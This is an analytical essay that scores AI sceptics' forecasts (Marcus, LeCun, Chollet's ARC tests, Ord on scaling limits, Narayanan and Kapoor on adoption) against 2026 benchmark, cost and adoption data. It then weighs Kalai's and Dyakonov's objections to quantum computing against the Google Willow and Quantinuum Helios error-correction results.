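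He predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026, and that AI would become an issue in that year's US midterm elections. The election forecast has held up, as voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*.

He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year the AI bubble peaked. By mid-November 2026, Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months, and shares of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had fallen 54%. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, took this as the bubble bursting, though he conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. The timing doesn't fit his forecast well. He thought Anthropic might still go public at $1.5 trillion, far more than it was worth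 in 2025. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, part of the fall followed the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, whom President Trump then moved to reinstate. A lower share price for Nvidia could slow AI by making money harder to raise, but it doesn't measure what the models can do.

Marcus has a better argument about method. He says companies no longer rely on enlarging their models and have built the hybrid he proposed, without admitting it. As evidence, Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that in March Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, more than 500,000 lines in all. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out. This infrastructure, called a harness, manages the model's permissions, tools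 and memory.

Marcus was right if any conventional program wrapped around a neural network counts as a hybrid, but that definition is so broad that his prediction could hardly have failed. In his 2022 essay, however, he wanted symbols to help with the reasoning itself, and in Claude Code the neural network still does most of the reasoning.

### LeCun and errors that add up

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, makes the narrower claim that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He would build systems that learn how the world works instead of predicting words.

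He made a more specific claim in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. That forecast failed within about a year, when chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

In talks from 2023 he gave a mathematical reason for pessimism. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time. If each fragment has a chance e of going wrong, and the model can never recover from a mistake, an answer n fragments long is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At one error per thousand fragments, an answer of 10,000 fragments would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula is correct if models cannot recover from mistakes, but models trained to reason can detect a mistake and go back. Agents can finish tasks that take a person a working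 week, which they could not do if errors piled up in this way.

A weaker version of the argument has not been refuted. *Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Will Prove in the End to be a Dead End* (Ephektikoi, 2026), a blog essay written with AI help, cites proofs that no large language model can eliminate false statements. Falling error rates are consistent with these proofs, because the rate can approach a minimum above zero. But people make errors too, so that minimum matters only if it is higher than a competent professional's error rate, and the proofs don't establish its value.

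LeCun's general claim is unresolved and may remain so. Developers now connect their leading models to tools and train them on images and problems with checkable answers as well as text. If one of these systems reached human level, LeCun could reasonably say it was no longer just a language model.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, took the more useful approach of building a test. He thought that developers could make a system skilled at almost any task by giving it enough training data, so a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns something new. In his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), published in 2019, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

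For five years the results supported Chollet. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI's models became vastly larger, but their scores on his ARC test rose only from 0% to about 5%. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, scored 76%. Chollet was right that bigger models alone would not solve the test, but the companies scaling up the models found the missing idea sooner than many sceptics expected.

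ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests and an annual contest, released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The best contest entry that year scored 24%, and ARC Prize (2025) concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. On 4 December 2026, about twenty months after the test's release, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize, and that the winner had scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winning system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

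One result gives some support to Chollet's view that ideas matter more than size. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is higher than the 2025 winning score, though the winners were scored on a separate, private set of puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. People can solve all of them, but the best score by a leading model at launch was 0.50%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) covered an analysis of 160 games played by two newer models, which both still scored below 1%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, a score that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous. Later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30%.

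ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. According to Faisal, other developers' models show similar gaps.

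| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, discounted the higher score because of the gap. The standard harness is the fairer way to compare models, and by that measure the test is not yet solved. But customers use a model together with its maker's software, so the higher score is closer to what the product can do. Better memory raised Astra's score from 63% to nearly 100% without changing its weights, and cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to $19,000.

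Astra wrote down the rules of each game in logical form and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Marcus had said AI would need to manipulate symbols, and Astra, a neural network, did so without a separate symbolic program.

Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard is fair because it commits him to conceding once it is met. The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and is meant to require new ideas. If most people can't pass it either, it won't measure the gap between people and AI that ARC was designed to expose.

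### Marking the sceptics

| Claim | Who and when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on text will never learn that objects move with a pushed table | LeCun, 2022 | Failed |
| Errors pile up, so long outputs go wrong | LeCun, 2023 | Failed in its strong form |
| No system does more than four of the Brundage tasks by the end of 2025 | Marcus, 2025 | Correct by his own count |
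| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Marcus, 2025 | Open for another year |
| Scaling will not reach AGI | Marcus, of his 2022 essay | Open |
| Language models are not a viable path to human-level AI | LeCun, restated 2026 | Open |
| Deep learning is perhaps near diminishing returns | Marcus, 2022 | Too vague |
| AGI still needs new ideas | ARC Prize, 2025 | Too vague, since any change of method could count |

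The sceptics have mostly been wrong when they named something a model could not learn to do. Their claims that still stand are about AGI, and they stand partly because no system has yet met a strict definition of it. Someone who expects AGI by 2035 would also expect the table to look like this. The record is strong evidence against predictions that deep learning will not pass a particular test by 2041, but only weak evidence against the view that it will never do every job.

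### Two more benchmarks, one of them broken

Scores on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, rose at a similar speed. Its hardest section, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set. It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI, and Epoch declared the section saturated. These results call for some caution because OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. The two scores are also only roughly comparable because the problems changed, but the correction can't explain such a large rise.

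Results outside the benchmarks point the same way. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. If the proof stands and a result by a person and a machine together counts, an event that some experts in 2025 gave only a 30% chance of happening by 2040 has happened fourteen years before that date.

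SWE-bench Verified shows that not every high score should be read this way. The benchmark has 500 real software faults for a model to repair, and the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. A model that repaired every fault correctly without having seen the problems before could therefore lose up to 16 points, so a score near 100% partly reflects memory or lucky guesses about what the tests required. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

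ARC-AGI-3 is harder to cheat on than SWE-bench because ARC Prize keeps the games used for scoring private. Its results are therefore better evidence of new ability, even though fixing software seems closer to ordinary work.

### Limits on computation, electricity and money

A more careful sceptic can accept these results and still expect progress to slow, because it has required enormous increases in computation. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI asks a panel of experts to review the field every five years. Its third report, which Constantin covered in November 2026, says that developers are running out of fresh, high-quality data for scaling and that computing power for the leading models has become too expensive. The panel did not say that progress would stop, but it foresees a change in method, with further gains coming from better algorithms, smaller models and longer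 reasoning.

Spending can't keep growing at its recent pace until 2041. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Three more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of the American economy. Investors would want to see profits long before then. The Stanford panel found that AI was "not yet paying its way", and Marcus cites a report that one family of Anthropic models cost $10 billion to develop.

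Supplies of electricity and memory chips also grow slowly. Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Several such sites need new power lines and generators, and local voters may object, as the November ballots showed. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, a type of chip that only three companies make in quantity, and a new factory takes years to build.

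A company pays to train a model once but pays to run it for every answer, and models that think for longer cost more per answer. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) puts that model's cost at $4 per task on a broad index of tests. That is cheap compared with an hour of a programmer's time but expensive for answering a customer's email. Prices for any fixed level of ability have fallen quickly, so cost is mainly a limit on using the newest models.

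Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has made the most detailed case for a slowdown. He argues that recent progress came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, and from letting models think longer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he estimated from OpenAI's published charts that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as 100 times as much thinking. Developers could increase reinforcement learning that much only because they started with so little. If it takes 1 of every 100 units of training computation, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9%. If it takes 50 of the 100, a tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. By 2025 at least one developer, xAI, was using about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for the earlier stage of training, so the period when large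 increases added little to the total was nearly over. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Epoch AI's published work is more optimistic, though much of it addresses a different question. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch examined power, chip production, data and signal delays within a huge machine. It concluded that a training run with about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the tightest limits. That is an estimate of how much computation developers could use, while Ord's argument is about how little each increase would improve the models, so both could be right.

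Epoch's index of benchmark results is more relevant. It rose about 14 points a year, with no sign of slowing by September 2026. This doesn't refute Ord, who predicted a slowdown only from 2027. If the index is still gaining 14 points a year at the end of 2028, he will have been wrong about at least the date.

Even if Ord is right and growth slows, AI could still be very capable in 2041, because METR's trend, if it continued, would reach that level years earlier. A slowdown would matter more for forecasts of AGI before 2030, and for reliability, where progress is already less certain.

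### Ability and use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the argument about benchmarks leaves out the main obstacle. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they separate improving AI methods from developing useful products and from getting people and organisations to adopt them. Methods can improve in months, but a hospital or a bank has to learn where a product fails, retrain staff, change its procedures and satisfy regulators. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. In a 2024 survey they cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

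Recent figures fit their account fairly well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at nearly 53% and says it spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. But the share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose only from 18% to 22% between November 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, half of all firms would use it by early 2031 and all of them by 2039, though adoption rarely follows a straight line. A firm also counts as a user whether it uses AI to run its accounts or to draft a newsletter.

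Companies' use of AI has grown more than its reported effect on profits. In August 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Marcus has cited a Bank of England study of about 10,000 business decision-makers that found limited productivity gains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’*. Surveys of managers are a crude measure, since few firms can separate AI's effect on profit from other factors.

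Software should show gains first, because programmers adopted AI early and a computer can check much of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT's Sloan School of Management described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Programmers were evidently held back more by other work than by writing code, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it, and persuading people to use it. The extra releases may also include many programs that few people wanted.

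Unreliability explains some of the gap. In 2025, when AI companies were promising digital workers, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a menu on a property website, as the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. Agents have improved greatly since then, but a higher test score doesn't guarantee a better product. TecStudio reported complaints from users of GPT-6.2 Astra in the same week that the model became the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judged it more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using a rival model. Leading developers have also delayed releases because their models behaved unreliably.

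Defenders of fast timelines reply that every general-purpose technology has been slow to produce economic gains. If AI took as long as electrification did in American factories, the gains would arrive between 2042 and 2062, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so weak profits in 2026 are no evidence that the technology has reached its limit. This is a good answer to Marcus's complaint about returns, but it doesn't support a forecast that people will rely on AI for most kinds of work by 2041. That would require firms to reorganise faster than they did for electricity. They may well do so, because software needs no new buildings and an AI system can help install itself. Census and profit figures from the next few years will be better evidence of whether this is happening than any benchmark.

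## Quantum error correction and the prediction that it would fail

The best-known sceptics of quantum computing made a bolder claim than Marcus or LeCun. They said that a large quantum computer would never work, because errors would pile up faster than any scheme could correct them. Since 2024, experiments by Google and Quantinuum have begun to test that claim. In both companies' machines, a logical qubit became more reliable as engineers added physical qubits, which the sceptics had given reasons to doubt. However, the machines mostly stored information and did little computing with it.

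### Checking qubits without reading them

A conventional computer can protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. A quantum computer can't do this, because quantum physics forbids copying an unknown state and because reading a qubit destroys its combination of 0 and 1. Quantum error-correcting codes avoid both problems by comparing qubits with one another.

In the simplest code, three physical qubits store one logical qubit as a combination of 000 and 111. The machine checks whether the first two qubits match and whether the last two match. For each of these parity checks, an extra qubit interacts with the pair, and the machine measures only the extra qubit. Since 000 and 111 each pass both checks, the results reveal nothing about the stored data. If the first qubit flips, only the first check fails. If the middle one flips, both fail, and if the last one flips, only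 the second fails. A decoder, a program on a conventional computer, infers the most likely error from this pattern and corrects for it.

A practical code must also handle phase flips, which reverse the sign of one of a qubit's amplitudes, so it has a second set of checks for them. The check qubits make errors too, so the machine repeats all the checks many times. Errors can also be partial, as when a control pulse turns a qubit slightly too far. Measuring the checks turns each partial error into either no error or a complete one, as Google's quantum and DeepMind teams explain in *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025).

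Google uses the surface code. A surface code of distance d is a square grid of d² data qubits with d² − 1 check qubits among them, or 2d² − 1 physical qubits in all, and it can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors. A distance-7 code therefore uses 97 qubits and can correct any three errors.

### The threshold, and the price of a good logical qubit

Each qubit added to an error-correcting code can itself fail, so a bigger code isn't always better. Researchers invented quantum error correction in 1995 and proved the threshold theorem a year later. According to the theorem, if every component fails less often than a fixed threshold rate, a machine can run a calculation of any length as reliably as desired. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019), an introductory guide, calls encoding above the threshold "self defeating". *Surface code quantum error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010)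 put the surface code's threshold at about 0.75%. Some earlier schemes that, like the surface code, used only interactions between neighbouring qubits needed error rates of 0.001% or less.

Below the threshold, the logical error rate per round follows an approximate formula:

ε(d) ≈ A × (p / p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

Here p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and A is a constant. Raising the distance by two multiplies the logical error rate by p/p_th, which is the same as dividing it by the suppression factor, Λ = p_th/p. If Λ is 2, each such increase halves the logical error rate.

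In 2024, the distance-7 logical qubit on Google's Willow chip failed in 0.143% of rounds, and each increase of two in code distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. Reaching one error per million rounds would require cutting the rate by a factor of 1,430. At the same suppression factor, nine more increases would cut it by a factor of about 940 and ten by about 2,010, so the distance would have to rise from 7 to 27. A distance-27 logical qubit needs 2 × 27² − 1, or 1,457, physical qubits. A hundred of them would need about 146,000 physical qubits, while Willow has 105.

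Better hardware quickly reduces that overhead. If engineers halved the physical error rate, the suppression factor would double to 4.28 and the distance-7 error rate would fall sixteenfold. Distance 15 would then be enough, at 449 physical qubits. Estimates of the qubits needed for a large machine therefore depend heavily on the assumed suppression factor. *Reducing quantum error correction overhead using soft information* (2025) notes that such estimates often assumed factors above 10 when superconducting devices had reached only about 2.

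### Kalai's prediction: errors that strike together

The threshold theorem assumes that errors are mostly local and only weakly correlated. The mathematician Gil Kalai has disputed this assumption for two decades. In *How Quantum Computers Can Fail* (2006), he proposed that when two parts of a quantum system are strongly correlated, their errors will be too, and that in a system with many such parts the errors will synchronise.

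Kalai's current version, in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), is more exact. He conjectures that every pair of entangled qubits, whose joint state can't be described one qubit at a time, has some chance of losing both qubits' information together, and that this chance is comparable to the chance of the same kind of error in a two-qubit gate.

The conjecture goes beyond the standard noise models when the two qubits have never shared a gate. Suppose a machine entangles qubit 1 with qubit 2, then qubit 2 with qubit 3, and then measures qubit 2 in the right way. Qubits 1 and 3 end up entangled. If each gate independently ruins its pair of qubits 0.5% of the time, qubits 1 and 3 are both ruined only when both gates fail, which happens 0.0025% of the time. Kalai predicts that they would be ruined together about 0.5% of the time, 200 times as often.

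In an error-correcting code, many or even all pairs of qubits are entangled or can become so through measurements of the others. Kalai shows what correlated pairs would do with a simple model. For any two qubits, the chance that at least one is hit in a given round is t, and the outcomes "only the first", "only the second" and "both" are equally likely. He proves that in a large machine, the chance that at least a fraction s of all the qubits are hit together is then at least

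t × (1 − 2s) / (3 × (1 − s))

The probability that a third of the qubits fail together in a given round is at least t/6. If t is 0.5%, this happens in at least one round in 1,200. A surface code can't correct that many errors, and adding qubits wouldn't help because the group of failing qubits would grow with the code.

If the conjecture is right, experiments should therefore find three things. The indirect three-qubit procedure should produce joint errors about as often as a direct gate. Far more parity checks should fail together in a single round than if errors were independent. And as engineers enlarge a code, its logical error rate should level off not far below the gate error rate.

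Kalai's second argument does not assume unusual noise. After work with Guy Kindler in 2014, he concluded that ordinary noise makes the output of small uncorrected quantum computers easy for a conventional computer to imitate. He thinks good error-correcting codes are even harder to make than a quantum computer that beats conventional ones, so he expects engineers to manage neither. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019) he predicted that near-term attempts at both would fail. He repeated the prediction in *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature* (2020), by which time Google had claimed to have beaten conventional computers. His prediction about codes is hard to score because he wrote of "good-quality" codes, which leaves room for argument.

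### Dyakonov's prediction: too many quantities to control

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov made a simpler objection in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018. He argued that a useful machine would need at least 1,000 qubits, and that describing their state takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 10³⁰⁰, far more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Each amplitude can vary continuously, and he concluded that nobody would ever control so many quantities.

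Operators control a quantum computer by setting the pulses that carry out its gates, not by setting each amplitude. The number of pulse settings grows roughly in line with the number of qubits, even though each added qubit doubles the number of amplitudes. Contrary to this argument, then, the doubling doesn't make control hopeless after a few dozen qubits. Similarly, it takes 2 to the power 1,000 probabilities to describe every possible result of tossing 1,000 coins, but nobody has to control those probabilities to toss the coins.

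In a 2025 Google experiment, a learning program adjusted just over a thousand control settings on a Willow chip while the chip ran error correction. In simulations of a distance-15 code, the program tuned tens of thousands of settings in about the same number of steps as for smaller codes. Dyakonov's argument fails in principle, but his worry about control has a practical version. The right settings drift, and operators have usually had to stop the machine to recalibrate it, but some future calculations would run for days or months.

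### What Google tested on Willow

Before 2023, codes usually got worse as they grew. That year Google reported that a distance-5 code of 49 qubits did better than a distance-3 code of 17, by a margin Physics World describes as slim. Google Quantum AI and its collaborators posted the Willow result in August 2024 as *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, and Nature published it that December.

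The team ran nine distance-3 codes, four distance-5 codes and one distance-7 code on the same 105-qubit chip. In each run they prepared a known logical state, repeated the checks for up to 250 rounds, read out the data qubits and compared the corrected result with the starting state. Each data point comes from 100,000 repetitions. The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 ± 0.02 with each increase of two in code distance. The distance-7 logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip. Better components helped a good deal, since average qubit lifetimes had risen from about 20 to 68 microseconds since the previous chip, according to Google Research.

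The Willow experiment tested only memory and ran no error-corrected logical gates. The quantum technology analyst Ezratty (2024) missed this in *Inside Google Willow* and corrected the post in February 2025, after a researcher at the French institute Inria pointed it out. The best figures also relied on decoding the data afterwards. Google did decode in real time on a different, 72-qubit chip, but only at distance 5, where the logical error rate rose from 0.27% to 0.35% per round.

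The experiment also found some of the correlated errors that worry Kalai. When the team deliberately added errors, the logical error rate scaled with an exponent only about 80% of the one in the formula, and they suspect excess correlations. Two known kinds of correlated error made up about 17% of their estimated error budget, and they expect that share to grow as other errors shrink. At distance 7, these correlations weakened error suppression but did not stop it.

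The press compares Helios with a rate of 772 errors per million rounds. That rate comes from the 2025 experiment, in which the learning program fine-tuned a Willow chip that engineers had already calibrated by hand. The 2024 rate was 1,430, so Google had nearly halved it in just over a year.

### What Quantinuum tested on Helios

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) published Quantinuum's result in a preprint, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, which journal referees had not yet reviewed. They tested the colour code at distances 3, 5 and 7. This relative of the surface code needs fewer qubits at a given distance but more complicated checks. Helios can move its ions so that any two can interact, which makes such checks easier.

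The logical error rate fell from 550 per million rounds at distance 3 to 38 at distance 5 and 5 at distance 7. The suppression factor was 12, more than five times Willow's. Google has also run a colour code at distance 5, but it had about 8,190 errors per million rounds, over 200 times the Helios rate for the same code.

| | Willow | Helios |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Surface | Colour |
| Physical qubits in the distance-7 code | 101, including 4 that remove leakage | 73 |
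| Logical errors per million rounds, distance 7 | 1,430 in 2024, 772 in 2025 | 5 |
| Suppression factor | 2.14 in 2024 | 12 |
| Rounds per run at distance 7 | Up to 250 in 2024 | 20 |
| Time per round | 1.1 microseconds | A few milliseconds |
| Logical gates in these tests | None | Clifford gates, at distances 3 and 5 |

The figure of 5 per million is uncertain because it is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of the distance-7 code, each 20 rounds long. Lavasani and colleagues divided three by 29,000 and then by 20.5, where the extra half round allows for errors in preparing the state. Google could fit a curve through many run lengths, but failures on Helios were too rare for that. Lavasani and colleagues give a range of 3 to 9 per million, which should contain the true rate about two times in three. By standard counting statistics, a 95% range would be about 1 to 15. Even 15 would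 be about a fiftieth of Willow's 772, so Helios's lead is secure, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

The suppression factor also depends on the decoder. It was 12 with a highly accurate program that is generally too slow for live use, 11 with a program that can keep up with the machine, and 7 and 8 with two neural networks that are also fast enough. The team did all the decoding after the experiment.

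A comparison per round also leaves out how long a round takes. The neural-network decoders need 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per round, and Lavasani and colleagues describe them as about ten times faster than the machine, which implies rounds of a few milliseconds. If a round takes three milliseconds, Helios held a logical qubit for about ten minutes per error, compared with about 1.4 milliseconds for Willow. Helios is therefore even further ahead as a memory than the per-round comparison suggests, but it computes more slowly because each of its rounds takes thousands of times longer than Willow's.

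Besides storing data on Helios, the team ran sequences of up to 209 random operations on pairs of logical qubits. At distance 5 the error was 7 per 100,000 operations, compared with 95 per 100,000 for bare physical qubits. This confirms the logical error figure that press reports attributed to New Scientist. But all these operations were Clifford gates, which a conventional computer can simulate easily. A universal quantum computer also needs non-Clifford gates, which Lavasani and colleagues didn't attempt. They also couldn't run the gate test at distance 7, because it needs two logical qubits and Helios has room for only one of that size. Each takes 73 qubits, of which 37 are data qubits.

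If the suppression factor held at 12, distance 9 would give an error rate of about 0.4 per million rounds with 121 physical qubits. In the worked example above, reaching one per million at Willow's 2024 performance took 1,457 physical qubits. This difference is the strongest reason in the result to move forecasts earlier, but it depends on extrapolating one step beyond three measured points.

### Kalai's answer, and his critics

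Kalai's latest paper is dated 29 September 2026, about two weeks before the Helios preprint, so it doesn't discuss that result. He still expects large quantum computers to be impossible and regards his conjecture as open. He sees no conclusive evidence yet even for a 20-qubit sampling test that should be much easier than making high-quality logical qubits. He also says a distance-15 surface code with the noise properties that error correction needs may be physically unattainable.

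The Helios data allow a rough check of the conjecture. For the 37 data qubits of the distance-7 code, the exact small-machine version of Kalai's model gives at least a 0.31 × t chance that four or more fail in the same round. Four errors can be enough to defeat this code. *Computing with many encoded logical qubits beyond break-even* (2026) puts the error of a Helios two-qubit gate at about 8 in 10,000. Taking that as t, the model predicts that four or more qubits fail together at least once in about 4,000 rounds. The logical qubit failed about once in 200,000 rounds. Even if only one such event in ten damaged the stored data, the failure rate would have been five times the measured rate.

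This calculation uses an illustrative model, and Kalai claims only that his t is comparable to the gate error. A much smaller t would fit the data, but then the conjecture would no longer be a reason to doubt that machines of useful size can work. Lavasani and colleagues also looked for correlations between parity checks and found significant ones only within a round and between neighbouring rounds. That rules out errors that linger, but Kalai asks for a count of how often unusually many checks fail at once in a single round, which they could make from the data they have.

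Something like his synchronised errors did appear in a separate Google test. The team ran a repetition code, a larger relative of the three-qubit code above that guards against only one kind of error at a time, for 20 billion rounds. The error rate fell steeply up to about distance 15, then levelled off at around one in ten billion because of six bursts of errors, about one an hour, each affecting roughly 30 neighbouring qubits. Google doesn't know what causes the bursts.

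These bursts are a real obstacle, but they don't fit Kalai's conjecture well. They occurred about once in three billion rounds, whereas synchronised errors at anything like the gate error rate would occur every few thousand rounds. Google's previous generation of chips had bursts every ten seconds, which Google attributed to high-energy particle impacts and largely stopped by redesigning a component. Kalai replies that known mechanisms, except cosmic rays, may turn out to produce the noise he predicts, and that apparent engineering difficulties could reflect a limit in principle. That is possible, but it makes the conjecture hard to refute, because any newly discovered correlated error could be taken as support for it and any repair dismissed as temporary.

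Kalai credits Craig Gidney, a Google researcher who designs quantum circuits, with a four-qubit simulation showing that the conjecture is incompatible with standard models in which errors are independent. An experiment with a few good qubits could therefore distinguish the conjecture from those models. Kalai quotes an objection that nobody will bother to run a dedicated experiment for an idea so unlikely, and calls it fair.

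The other dispute is over whether quantum processors have already beaten conventional computers. Kalai and several statisticians have questioned the data behind Google's 2019 claim. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered in *The Google Willow thing* (December 2024) that the 2019 experiment no longer mattered much, because Google and several other groups had since reported stronger ones. If those later results are sound, Kalai's second argument has failed, because it ruled them out.

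Kalai's remark about distance 15 gives readers something definite to watch for. A surface code of that distance needs 449 physical qubits and a colour code 337. With a suppression factor of 12, the colour code would fail about once in four billion rounds, or once in nearly five months at three milliseconds a round. But an error floor close to the gate error rate would show up within minutes, so if Kalai is right, that will be easy to confirm.

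### What still stands in the way

Even without a limit in principle, engineers have to solve several problems together. One is leakage, in which a qubit slips out of its two working states into another energy level. Gates that involve a leaked qubit spread errors to its neighbours. Each barium ion in Helios has six such levels. Lavasani and colleagues used laser pulses to return leaked ions to their working states while the machine was cooling and moving other ions, so the pulses added no time. The pulses cut the logical error rate by a factor of four at distance 3 and eight at distance 5. Leakage still accounts for an estimated 41% of the error budget, though the pulses have turned most of it into ordinary errors that the code can handle.

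If decoding doesn't keep up with the machine, unprocessed results accumulate and the calculation can slow down exponentially. Google's real-time decoder kept pace at distance 5 for a million rounds, with an average delay of 63 microseconds. A distance-27 code produces about 30 times as many check results per round as a distance-5 code. Decoders have far more time on ion machines, but Quantinuum timed its decoders on recorded data, so the timings exclude the delays of connecting them to the machine's controls.

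Logical gates are further behind than memory. The usual way to perform a hard operation uses up a magic state, a logical qubit that the machine has specially prepared and checked. Each use depends on a decoded measurement, so the calculation can't continue until the decoder finishes. Quantinuum's *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) tested another code that packs two logical qubits into one block, and found 28 errors per 100,000 two-qubit Clifford gates with the checks running. In its simulations, the error rate falls to between one per million and one per hundred million only with better physical qubits.

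Complete quantum programs have failed more often than the error rates of their components would predict. *Fault-tolerant execution of error-corrected quantum algorithms* (2026) ran small but complete algorithms on two Quantinuum machines, using the smallest colour code. One algorithm, for solving linear equations, used 14 magic states and 28 two-qubit gates. With component error rates of about one in a thousand, it should have failed 1% to 4% of the time, but it failed substantially more often. Forecasters who estimate a program's failure rate from the error rates of single components are therefore likely to be too optimistic.

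Larger machines are also harder to build. Each superconducting qubit needs control and readout signals, which cables carry into a refrigerator near absolute zero, and wiring 100,000 qubits is very different from wiring 100. Ions need less wiring per qubit but have to move to the zones where gates take place. Helios has eight of these zones, and its 98 ions take turns in them. Its gate error is 8 in 10,000, or about 20 in 10,000 once errors from waiting are included. Memory errors, mostly from moving the ions, make up 36% of the error budget at distance 7. A larger machine will need many more zones to avoid longer queues.

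Quantinuum told Live Science that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 physical qubits on a future ion machine and 900,000 on a competing superconducting one. The company has a commercial interest in that comparison, but Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, an outside expert, agreed that a scaled-up version of its Helios machine could become useful with fewer than a million physical qubits.

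Ion machines are also much slower. A billion rounds of checks would take Willow's hardware about 18 minutes, but at three milliseconds a round they would take an ion machine 35 days. The difference in time per logical gate is smaller, because Helios needed only one round for every seven logical gates, while surface codes on fixed chips normally need about as many rounds per gate as the code's distance. At distance 27, the ion machine would be about 15 times slower rather than nearly 3,000 times, provided that a much larger machine could still finish a round in three milliseconds.

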